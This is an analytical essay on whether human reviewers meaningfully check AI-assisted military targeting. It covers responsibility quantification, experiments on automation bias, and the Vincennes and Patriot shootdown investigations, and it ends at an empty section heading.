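Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that requires only a record of how the machine classified each case and what the person then chose. The two Tel Aviv engineers base it on entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses how uncertain an outcome is before one learns it. The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A bent coin that lands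 heads 95 percent of the time has 0.29 bits, because anyone who bets on heads will usually be right. For an outcome *X* whose possible values have probabilities *p*, the formula is:

H(X) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Let *Y* be the machine's classification of a case, "target" or "not a target", and *X* the reviewer's choice to attack or not. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the reviewer's choice once one knows the machine's classification. Douer and Meyer divide this by the whole uncertainty about the choice:

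contribution = H(X|Y) ÷ H(X)

If the machine's classification always predicts the reviewer's choice, the contribution is 0. If it is no help in predicting the choice, the contribution is 1. To find the top half of the fraction, one takes the entropy of both variables together and subtracts the machine's:

H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

The engineers' later paper on their experiments prints H(X) as the last term, which is a slip. The 2018 paper has it right.

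Suppose a machine marks half of all cases "target", and a reviewer agrees with 95 percent of its classifications, overturning both kinds equally often. The two agree on "target" in 47.5 percent of cases and on "not a target" in another 47.5 percent, and each kind of disagreement makes up 2.5 percent. The joint entropy of these four combinations is 1.29 bits. Subtracting the one bit of entropy in the machine's classifications leaves 0.29 bits. The reviewer's choices also split evenly, so H(X) is one bit, and dividing by it gives a contribution of 0.29. The contribution falls to 0.08 with 99 percent agreement and to 0 with total agreement.

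These scores do not measure the share of decisions a reviewer changed. The reviewer who scored 0.29 changed only 5 percent of the outcomes. A reviewer who reversed the machine every time would change all of them and score 0, because the machine's output would still predict every choice.

Douer and Meyer also calculated how a perfectly rational reviewer would score in a simplified weapon system. The machine and the reviewer each take a separate reading of an object, for instance one electromagnetic and one optical. Targets tend to give higher readings than other objects, but the ranges overlap. Sensitivity is the distance between the average reading for targets and the average for other objects, measured in standard deviations. If the machine and the reviewer have the same high sensitivity, the reviewer scores between 0.4 and 0.6. The score drops below 0.2 once the machine is more than twice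 as sensitive as the reviewer, and is close to zero beyond three times. A low score doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer is lazy, because a rational reviewer with poor information mostly defers to the machine.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer's reading is independent of the machine's, but many real reviewers are less independent than that. Someone who sees only the machine's label and shares its designers' aims has no rational reason to depart from it. Douer and Meyer conclude that people contribute significantly only when they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information. They call demands that merely require a human in the loop potentially "misleading and futile". Ignoring time pressure, their model gives the same score whether a person must approve each attack or can only stop it.

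### Two experiments with rectangles

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. In each trial, a rectangle representing an item appeared on a screen for 30 seconds. Defective items tended to be longer than intact ones, but the lengths overlapped. A small square showed how a classification system had judged the item, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

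Half the students saw rectangles whose lengths overlapped heavily, so these students judged them poorly. The other half had an easier task. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69 percent of the time and the other 87 percent, for 100 trials each. The first 50 trials with each system were mainly practice.

| Student's own ability | Accuracy of the system | Predicted contribution | Measured contribution |
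|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 69% | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | 87% | 12% | 46% |
| Good | 69% | 87% | 85% |
| Good | 87% | 47% | 60% |

The large discrepancy is in the second row. Students who were bad at the task overrated their own judgement and gave too little weight to a system that was much better than they were. They would have done better if they had ignored the rectangle and copied the coloured square. A higher human contribution meant worse decisions here, so maximising the score would be a mistake.

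In the second experiment, 30 more students did the hard version of the task with two systems of equally high sensitivity. One weighed the two kinds of mistake as the students' payoffs did. The other almost never missed a defective item but flagged 65 percent of the intact ones, so only about half of its red signals were right. The model predicted that the students would contribute 12 percent with the matching system and 73 percent with the over-cautious one. They actually contributed 43 and 85 percent. The 43 percent is close to the 46 percent found in the earlier experiment. The 85 percent suggests that targeting software set to flag every possible launcher would leave most of the sorting to the reviewers, who would need time for it.

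In both experiments people relied on the machine too little, the opposite of the automation bias that critics of AI targeting fear. The setting may partly explain this. The students had half a minute to judge a single length and learned at once whether they were right. A targeting officer weighs many kinds of evidence and may never learn whether the target was identified correctly. Douer and Meyer leave the effect of decision time to future work, so their results can't show how a reviewer's contribution changes when the review shrinks from 30 minutes to one.

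The students also rated their own contribution, and their average ratings closely followed the measured pattern. But the ratings depended more on how good the system seemed than on what the students had done. An officer's account of how much the review added may also depend a good deal on the software's reputation.

### What the score misses

The measure reflects whether the reviewer departs from the machine, but not whether the reviewer was right to do so. Suppose a machine misclassifies 50 of 1,000 cases, half of them in each direction. A perfect reviewer reverses exactly those 50 and scores 0.29. A reviewer who reverses 5 percent of the cases at random also scores 0.29 on average, but leaves about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as there would be without any review.

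A high agreement rate is ambiguous in the same way. If the machine is right 99 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 99 percent of the time and scores 0.08. A careless reviewer who overturns 1 percent of cases at random has the same agreement rate and score. Telling them apart requires knowing which cases the machine got wrong and how many of those the reviewer caught. Exercises can provide this information because the organisers know the right answers, but in war it is often missing.

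A more awkward problem arises when reviewers see only the cases the machine has marked "target", as happens when software gives them a list. *Y* then never varies, so knowing it removes no uncertainty about the reviewer's choice. The top and bottom of the fraction become equal, and the score is 1 for any mixture of approvals and rejections, even if the reviewer rejects only one target in a thousand. If the reviewer approves everything, the top and bottom are both zero and the score is undefined.

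The 2018 weapon model avoids this because its human also sees the objects that the machine has dismissed and may attack them. One can imitate that by counting everything the software screened. Suppose the software examined 10,000 buildings and listed 1,000, and a reviewer approved 950 of those, while nobody looked at the other 9,000. The reviewer's contribution is 1 on the list alone but 0.06 over all 10,000 buildings, even though the reviewer's work is the same. Anyone publishing a figure of this kind would therefore need to state which cases it covers.

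The score is also an average over many cases. It assumes that the reviewer and the machine behave consistently, so fatigue, learning or a software update can make it out of date. Recalculating it periodically can keep it current, but an average cannot show how carefully someone examined a particular building. Douer and Meyer say that they do not assess responsibility for a single past event.

Davidovic (2022), a philosopher who has worked on military ethics, describes in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* how developers can design a targeting system so that its operators agree with it. Developers test the system and its operators together, and if they perform badly, the developers often change the display. In one imagined case, testers keep distrusting correct identifications when the target is beside something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove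 the misleading object from the screen, and the testers then correctly accept the machine's answer. Accuracy improves, but operators lose a detail that might have led them to object when the bus is real. For Davidovic, this casts doubt on whether the remaining oversight is meaningful. The thought experiment can't establish how often this happens, but it shows why rising agreement during testing is poor evidence of good review.

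### Control before and after the approval

When a reviewer approves 99 percent of a list, whoever decides what goes on the list has far more influence than the reviewer over what the force attacks. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* calls for human control before, during and after the use of a weapon, at the most basic tactical level. Davidovic gives two examples of how this can work. With CODE, an American project for groups of drones, an operator draws a box around the area to search, later confirms each target and then accepts the plan of attack. On ships with the Aegis air defence system, the commander chooses in advance how much the system may do by itself against each kind of threat.

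Designers also affect how well operators perform. DiNapoli cites the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker near Singapore, which killed ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

The score threshold may be the most powerful setting in AI-assisted targeting. If the software gives each candidate a confidence score, somebody has to decide how high a candidate must score to reach a reviewer. In the earlier hypothetical, 100 of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, and a careful check missed 20 of the errors. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the list to 500, with 20 errors. It removes as many errors as the careful check and takes no analyst time, but it also discards 420 genuine targets. The 20 remaining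 errors are the ones the software scored highest. If an old database entry clearly records the bus company's compound as a missile store, the compound may well be among them.

Commanders can also exclude whole categories of target. A ban on attacking schools does not protect a school that the database records as a barracks. A ban based on something harder to get wrong, such as distance from the town, could save the bus depot even though nobody knew it was one, but it would also spare real missile stores in the same area.

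A ceiling on permitted civilian harm depends on an estimate of who is inside and near the target. If staff mistake a building for a missile store, they may also assume that the people inside are soldiers and so underestimate the civilian harm. The ceiling might still block the strike because of the houses next door. More often, it will limit how many people the mistake kills without revealing the mistake.

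Limits on area and time keep a decision close to the facts it was based on. Article 36 argued in 2016 that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or longer period of operation always means less control, because people and objects move and the commander's intentions may change. If approvals expire after a day, somebody has to review the target again, but the second review can expose the depot only if it includes a new image of the yard.

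Davidovic thinks choosing one target is not significantly different morally from drawing a box around an area and defining the targets inside it, provided that the information is equally good. The argument depends mostly on that condition. A general description like "long vehicles inside a walled military site" can't include what a person would learn by looking at a particular site, such as that the vehicles there have rows of passenger windows.

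A person with the power to halt an attack can save a particular target if someone notices a problem while the aircraft is on its way. The person needs a current view of the site, a working link to the crew and enough time to use it. Three of the four definitions that DiNapoli compares require some ability to intervene. DiNapoli considers this requirement too strict, partly because many states already use defensive weapons that don't allow intervention. That objection is reasonable for defense against an incoming missile, but a planned strike on a building usually leaves more time.

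An audit after a strike is too late to save the building that was hit, but it may protect others whose labels come from the same old database. For that, the auditors have to establish what the building was, as well as whether the bomb destroyed it.

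## Experiments on whether people catch wrong machine advice

In war, reviewers may never learn which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by deciding in advance which advice will be wrong and counting how many people accept it. The studies closest to targeting have tested students, civilians, officer cadets and soldiers. People followed random advice more often than not in some of these studies and barely used the machine's advice in others.

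### Two simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 students to play the controller of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, the student saw eight aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, meaning enemy fighters, and four with a tilde, meaning civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the student had to say which mark it had carried. A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, gave its own answer. The student answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

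Before starting, students saw photographs of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. The instructions also said that enemies left alive would kill civilians, so a student could not protect civilians by never firing.

The robot disagreed with the student in half of the rounds, whoever was right, and did not analyse the pictures. When it disagreed, students reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time and made a decision about the missile that went against their first identification 61.9 percent of the time. When it agreed, they kept their answer 98.8 percent of the time. Students' first answers were right in 72.1 percent of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, little better than chance.

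The second experiment used the same task with 423 American adults online. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their identification 67.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The accuracy drops in both experiments cover only rounds with a disagreement. People almost never changed an answer the robot agreed with, so the loss over all rounds was roughly half as large.

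The machine's appearance made little difference to how often people gave way, which matters here because targeting software looks nothing like a talking humanoid. Some of the online participants worked with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, and they gave way in 65.1 percent of disagreements, compared with 67.9 percent for the humanoid.

Participants had some reason to give way to the robot. The mark had disappeared, so they could only weigh an uncertain memory against the robot's answer. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 55 out of 100, with an average of 49 among those who gave way and 66 among those who stood firm. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but not that its answers were random, and the online participants rated it as better at the task than themselves.

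Participants did have one clue, which was how often the machine agreed with them. If two observers make unrelated errors and agree only half the time, at least one of them must be guessing. But participants couldn't tell which one from twelve rounds without feedback, and people who already doubt their memory will tend to suspect themselves. The experiments therefore show strong deference to a machine that sounds competent, but they provide little evidence about how well people check its advice when they have something to check it against.

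Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than an identification of enemies. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist wrong advice to kill more than wrong advice to hold fire. This tendency would help a reviewer whose software mostly proposes targets.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

Kahn and colleagues gave participants more information to base their decisions on. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, using the task from an earlier survey. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes that earlier survey, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 civilians from it who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

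Participants had to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. In the next ten rounds, part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The experiment randomized the kind of adviser, the description and whether the advice was right.

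The West Point paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their minds. In the first, civilians' final answers differed from their initial ones in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, and cadets' in 14 percent. In the second, the rates are 11.6 percent for civilians and 6.5 percent for cadets, but the paper never defines what these are percentages of, so they can only be compared with each other. In both sets, cadets changed their minds about 40 percent less often than civilians.

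The advice was right about as often as it was wrong, so a low switching rate does not in itself show good judgement. Kahn and colleagues therefore looked separately at the easier rounds with an AI adviser, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer.

| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer, as a share of all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
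| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The paper's reported automation bias rates of 9.0 and 3.9 percent understate the problem. Judging by the number of rounds, they are shares of all the easier rounds with an AI adviser, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. The model estimates are more useful because they show how often people followed the advice when it was wrong, which was nearly one time in five for civilians and about one time in twelve for cadets.

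The last row is the paper's measure of algorithm aversion. On this measure, both groups rejected right advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this is weak evidence that aversion is the bigger problem. The measure counts everyone who did not switch, which seems to include people who had already given the right answer. If half the advice was right, 44.4 percent of all rounds is almost nine-tenths of the rounds with right advice. Cadets cannot have rejected good advice that often, since they got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and must often have agreed with the machine already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

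The gap between cadets and civilians is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Civilians got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have little reason to reject advice. A difference remains after adjusting for practice scores, although five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped but say they can't prove it.

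Cadets were also influenced by what they heard about testing. In the second set of figures, they switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians' rates were almost the same for both descriptions. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI hardly mattered to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response to testing as a sign that their trust is well calibrated. In the experiment, however, "tested" advisers were wrong as often as the others. A real test record should carry some information, so relying on it is reasonable if the tests resemble the war, but it won't help cadets notice that a well-tested system is wrong about a particular building.

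In the nine-country survey, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched to its advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among those with a little more background and 16 percent among those with the most. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn about AI, a short introductory course could make reviewers rely on the software more.

### Military personnel who ignored or distrusted the machine

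*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner using a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, each showing a stranger carrying a gun or something harmless, such as a camera or phone. The trainees could shoot by clicking a mouse, but the rules required them to positively identify hostile intent first. Some clips had boxes and labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

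The labels made no statistically significant difference, whether right or wrong. In one series of clips, the fitted model, read as a standard logit, implies that the trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when the stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger carried a camera. They often shot people they should have spared, so accurate labels could have helped, but such labels did not detectably reduce these mistakes. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

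Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees ignored the labels because the briefing had warned that they could be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, since Holbrook's robot gave a similar warning and people followed its advice anyway. They also suggest, more convincingly, that the trainees could see the stranger for themselves, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool.

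The largest military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. Its abstract, which Schneier on Security reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no automation bias. Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars often assume, without testing it, that reviewers will rubber-stamp a machine's output, and the study is the best evidence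 so far in his favor.

The reported outcome is approval, so the study does not show that participants caught errors. A reviewer can reject more recommendations without getting better at finding the wrong ones. In the earlier hypothetical of 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, someone who distrusts the software and rejects a fifth of them at random still approves 80 wrong targets and rejects 180 genuine ones. The study also leaves unclear whether the extra detail helped participants judge better or only reassured them. Finally, it compares the software with human officers, and people could trust software less than a colleague while trusting both too much.

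### What changes how much people check

People may almost stop checking a machine that is always right. In *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* (2012), Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues gave 100 young adults a simulated battle map and 10 seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and the friendly artillery that should engage it. Software recommended a pair. Participants could accept it, choose another, or first click a button to see the relevant distances. They almost never clicked the button during a block of 50 rounds, lasting less than nine minutes, in which the software made no mistakes.

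The software then began to make mistakes in a fifth of the rounds. Participants still seldom checked its correct recommendations, but some checked the wrong ones much more often, presumably because something on the map looked odd. This selective checking is an efficient use of time, but it works only if the error is visible on the screen. An out-of-date database entry, like the one for the bus company's compound, gives no visible sign that it is wrong.

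The researchers had chosen participants with one of two versions of a gene that affects dopamine levels in the brain. On rounds with wrong advice, one group was right 86.5 percent of the time and the other 75.4 percent. Without any software, they had scored about the same, 83.9 and 82.5 percent, so only the second group did worse with wrong advice than with none. Parasuraman and colleagues want larger studies before anyone selects staff by their genes, and they note that similar links for other genes have been weak and inconsistent. Whatever the cause, people with the same training and the same screen differed a great deal, and an average catch rate for a whole staff could hide those differences.

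In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, participants searched images of luggage for targets, with and without an automated aid. They were right 90.4 percent of the time under low time pressure and 83.7 percent under high time pressure. Most of the extra errors were missed targets rather than false alarms. Accuracy was slightly lower with the aid (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent). A targeting reviewer looking for signs of civilian life does a similar job, and a miss there means leaving a school or a clinic on the target list.

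The evidence on workload is less direct. In the nine-country survey, people switched answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Horowitz and Kahn changed both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden in those rounds, so the effect of each is unclear. The figure also includes switches to right answers. Older research, such as a 2004 paper by Cummings on time-critical decision support, mostly concerned pilots or automation that did not use AI.

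Accountability may help, depending on what it involves. Parasuraman and colleagues write that merely urging users to be accountable does not reduce automation bias, but an experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 2000 found less of it among people who had to account for their accuracy. None of the military studies above varied accountability. In a headquarters, its effect would presumably depend on what superiors ask about, since an officer who has to explain every delay but not every approval has an incentive to check less.

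Some interfaces also encourage checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs prompt users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations can help, but simplistic or very demanding ones can increase misplaced trust. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of interfaces that show how a system reached its proposal, describes studies in which people became better at both accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones. In some studies they also responded faster. Measuring both kinds of decision is a better test of an interface than measuring whether approvals went up, but any improvement still depends on the display containing the information that exposes the error.

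### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments makes sense if people weigh their confidence in themselves against their confidence in the machine. Holbrook's participants were relying on a fading memory and the robot seemed capable, so they usually deferred to it. The Australian trainees were watching the stranger on film and paid little attention to the labels. The West Point cadets, who were fairly good at recognising aircraft, followed wrong advice less often than civilians who could barely do the task.

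Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, observed more directly how people weigh a machine's estimate against their own. Their 89 participants estimated the proportions of two colours in a display, saw a machine's estimate and then answered again. The most common response was to move part of the way towards the machine's estimate. Most participants did not become more suspicious when that estimate was far from their own, so they moved the same proportion of the way towards a very wrong estimate as towards a nearly right one.

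A reviewer who must approve or reject a target can't split the difference between their own judgment that a building is a school and the software's label of missile store. With the same moderate trust in the machine, an unsure person will give way to it and a confident one will ignore it. Researchers may report giving way as automation bias and ignoring the machine as algorithm aversion. It therefore matters whether the reviewer has good reason to be confident. A reviewer who has only the software's label is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants.

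Feedback also affects how much people rely on a machine. Love and colleagues describe a study in which people who saw an algorithm make a mistake lost more trust in it than people who saw a human make the same mistake lost in the human. The students in Douer and Meyer's rectangle experiments, who learned the right answer after every trial, also relied on the machine too little. Holbrook's participants never learned whether the robot had been right. Targeting staff are probably in a similar position, because damage assessment can record a strike on the wrong building as a success.

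The experiments also differed from AI-assisted targeting in the order of events. Holbrook's participants and the West Point cadets had to commit to an answer before they heard from the adviser, whereas in targeting the recommendation comes first and the reviewer may never form a separate opinion. Forming an opinion first could make it easier to notice a disagreement, in which case these experiments would underestimate how often real reviewers accept errors. This is a guess, because the experiments did not compare the two orders.

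### From a few minutes to weeks of work

The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, but an analyst may review targets for weeks while tired, with a growing queue and a commander waiting. Volunteers who know that researchers are observing them may take more care over 12 decisions than an analyst takes over the fiftieth of the day.

Errors were also far more frequent in the experiments than anyone would accept in a working system. About half of the advice in the aircraft task was wrong. If an analyst instead sees 50 recommendations a day and 2 percent are wrong, there is one error a day and the other 49 checks find nothing. Parasuraman's participants stopped checking within minutes when most checks found nothing wrong. An analyst could well check even less after weeks of this, especially if nobody reports the missed errors back.

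Other differences could make real reviewers better than these participants. Analysts know their subject, can call a colleague who knows the town, and may have hours to review a planned target. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task bears no resemblance to real military threat detection. The percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates of how many errors a targeting staff would miss.

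The hardest difference to overcome between these experiments and real target review is the kind of error. Wherever participants could verify the advice, they could find the answer on the screen, in the shape of a wing or the distance between two units. Because these tasks test only whether people notice that a machine has misread good evidence, a reviewer with a perfect score on the aircraft task could still miss that the evidence itself was false or out of date, and approve the bus depot as a target.

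The experiments support two modest conclusions about targeting. A person who makes the final decision may still miss an error, even an obvious one, and people don't always defer to machines. Both tendencies appeared in simple conditions, without fatigue or orders from above, so an armed force can't assume that its own reviewers are free of either.

Some of the studies measured speed and error together. In Parasuraman's study, software that was always right helped people decide faster and raised their accuracy from about 83 to 94 percent. People were slower and less accurate on rounds with wrong advice than on rounds with right advice. The group that checked wrong advice more often was also faster on those rounds, so checking need not slow people down when one click brings up everything relevant. The luggage study varied the time pressure and measured the resulting errors. *Adaptable Automation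 Transparency*, a 2025 experiment, recorded how often people rejected a wrong plan and how long they took, but it counted only the time for correct decisions, which leaves out how long people thought before accepting a bad plan.

The recent experiments on strikes and aircraft can't show how many more errors people would catch in a review of several minutes than in one of 20 seconds, because none of them compared the two. Holbrook and colleagues set no time limit on the decision. Dobos and colleagues report whether trainees chose correctly but not how long they took. Kahn and colleagues used two time limits only three seconds apart and took their error rates from the easier rounds alone.

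## Air defence accidents and the argument for speed

The experiments could not reproduce the fear and noise that crews experience when they believe they are under attack. Air defence crews have made fatal mistakes in those conditions, and official investigators have reconstructed some of these mistakes almost second by second.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis system, whose radar and computers track many aircraft at once. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry for the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Because Aegis recorded its data on tape, his team could compare what the crew remembered with what their screens had shown.

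Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. The ship's radar picked up the airliner 47 nautical miles away, and about seven minutes later two missiles hit it. Captain Rogers, the ship's commander, heard of a possible threat only about four minutes before deciding to fire, and for much of that time he was occupied with the boats and a jammed gun. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

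The tapes show that the airliner climbed steadily, stayed inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor and sent a transponder code of the type that civilian aircraft use, although military aircraft can send it too. Aegis did not identify aircraft types, so the crew had to judge the type themselves.

The crew's first mistake was to label Flight 655 an F-14 fighter. An operator queried its transponder with a separate control unit and briefly saw a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The unit did not follow moving aircraft automatically, and the operator had left it set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds, so it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator had also checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. One officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to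 acknowledge this, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

The second mistake is harder to explain. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting over the internal circuit that it was descending towards the ship, while his own screen showed it above 11,000 feet and climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is convinced that an attack has begun unconsciously distorts the data to fit that belief. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without looking at the altitude readout in front of him. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

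Checking that readout would have taken a few seconds, so there was time to do it even under this very short deadline, but nobody did. It is less clear whether the check would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the report was unlikely to have decided the matter, because the aircraft was still closing at five or six miles a minute and had not answered repeated warnings. Its pilot, busy with the climb and with air traffic control, was probably not listening to the emergency channel. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone.

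Rogers had also asked his superior, the commander of the regional task force, for agreement to fire. The commander agreed on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no usable live data link and could not verify what the Vincennes crew told him, so his approval added no independent evidence. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, did have such evidence because it was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it would not pass close to his own ship, and some of his crew thought it was an airliner. Rogers mentioned none of this in his account of why he fired.

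The mistaken belief that the aircraft had been descending persisted after the attack. The crew of Vincennes reported that it had been at 7,800 feet and descending. One supervisor remembered the same figure, which investigators matched to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreck fell towards the sea. Crowe also described the aircraft as diving in his first public account, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Without the tapes, the crew's sincere but mistaken testimony might have become the official history.

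### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects and classifies airborne objects and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve firing, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The symbol on the battery crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

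The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) traces the wrong classification to several causes. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder should have identified the jet as friendly but did not reply, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture.

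If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and had prepared them more for generic threats than for false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's own inquiry found the crew had followed procedures and rules. Disciplining them would therefore not have fixed the training and rules that led them to fire.

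After this accident, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot on and off since the late 1970s, describes what they did. Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

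Central Command's summary differs in that the battery mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. In both versions, people acted on a false classification. In Hawley's version, the improvised safeguard also meant that an order to get ready had the effect of an order to fire.

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews, because it came out of the 1991 Gulf War with too much faith in Patriot's automatic mode and then reduced its crews' experience and training. He had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper. A general who asked him for help in 2004 described the operators' job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by "one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a mostly automatic system. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever the policy on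 human control.

The same automation protected people. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same airspace as those nine missiles. The board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were three million and the system mistook one in a million for a missile, it would report three false missiles in addition to the nine real ones. An extremely accurate classifier can therefore still be wrong in a large share of the cases where it recommends firing. The board wanted operators to have more control, but it accepted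 that defending against a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system.

Tighter control also has risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain permission. No more missiles came, so the delay did no harm.

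The accidents on the Vincennes and in Kuwait call for different checks. The Vincennes crew rejected correct data, and a crew member could have exposed the false report of a descent by reading the ship's own display. In Kuwait, the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, which rereading their display would have confirmed. They needed a wider air picture, a working identification signal or another half-minute to watch the aircraft's path. Telling operators to trust the machine more might have helped on the Vincennes, but the Army had already taught the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado to do so.

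### Who sets the deadline

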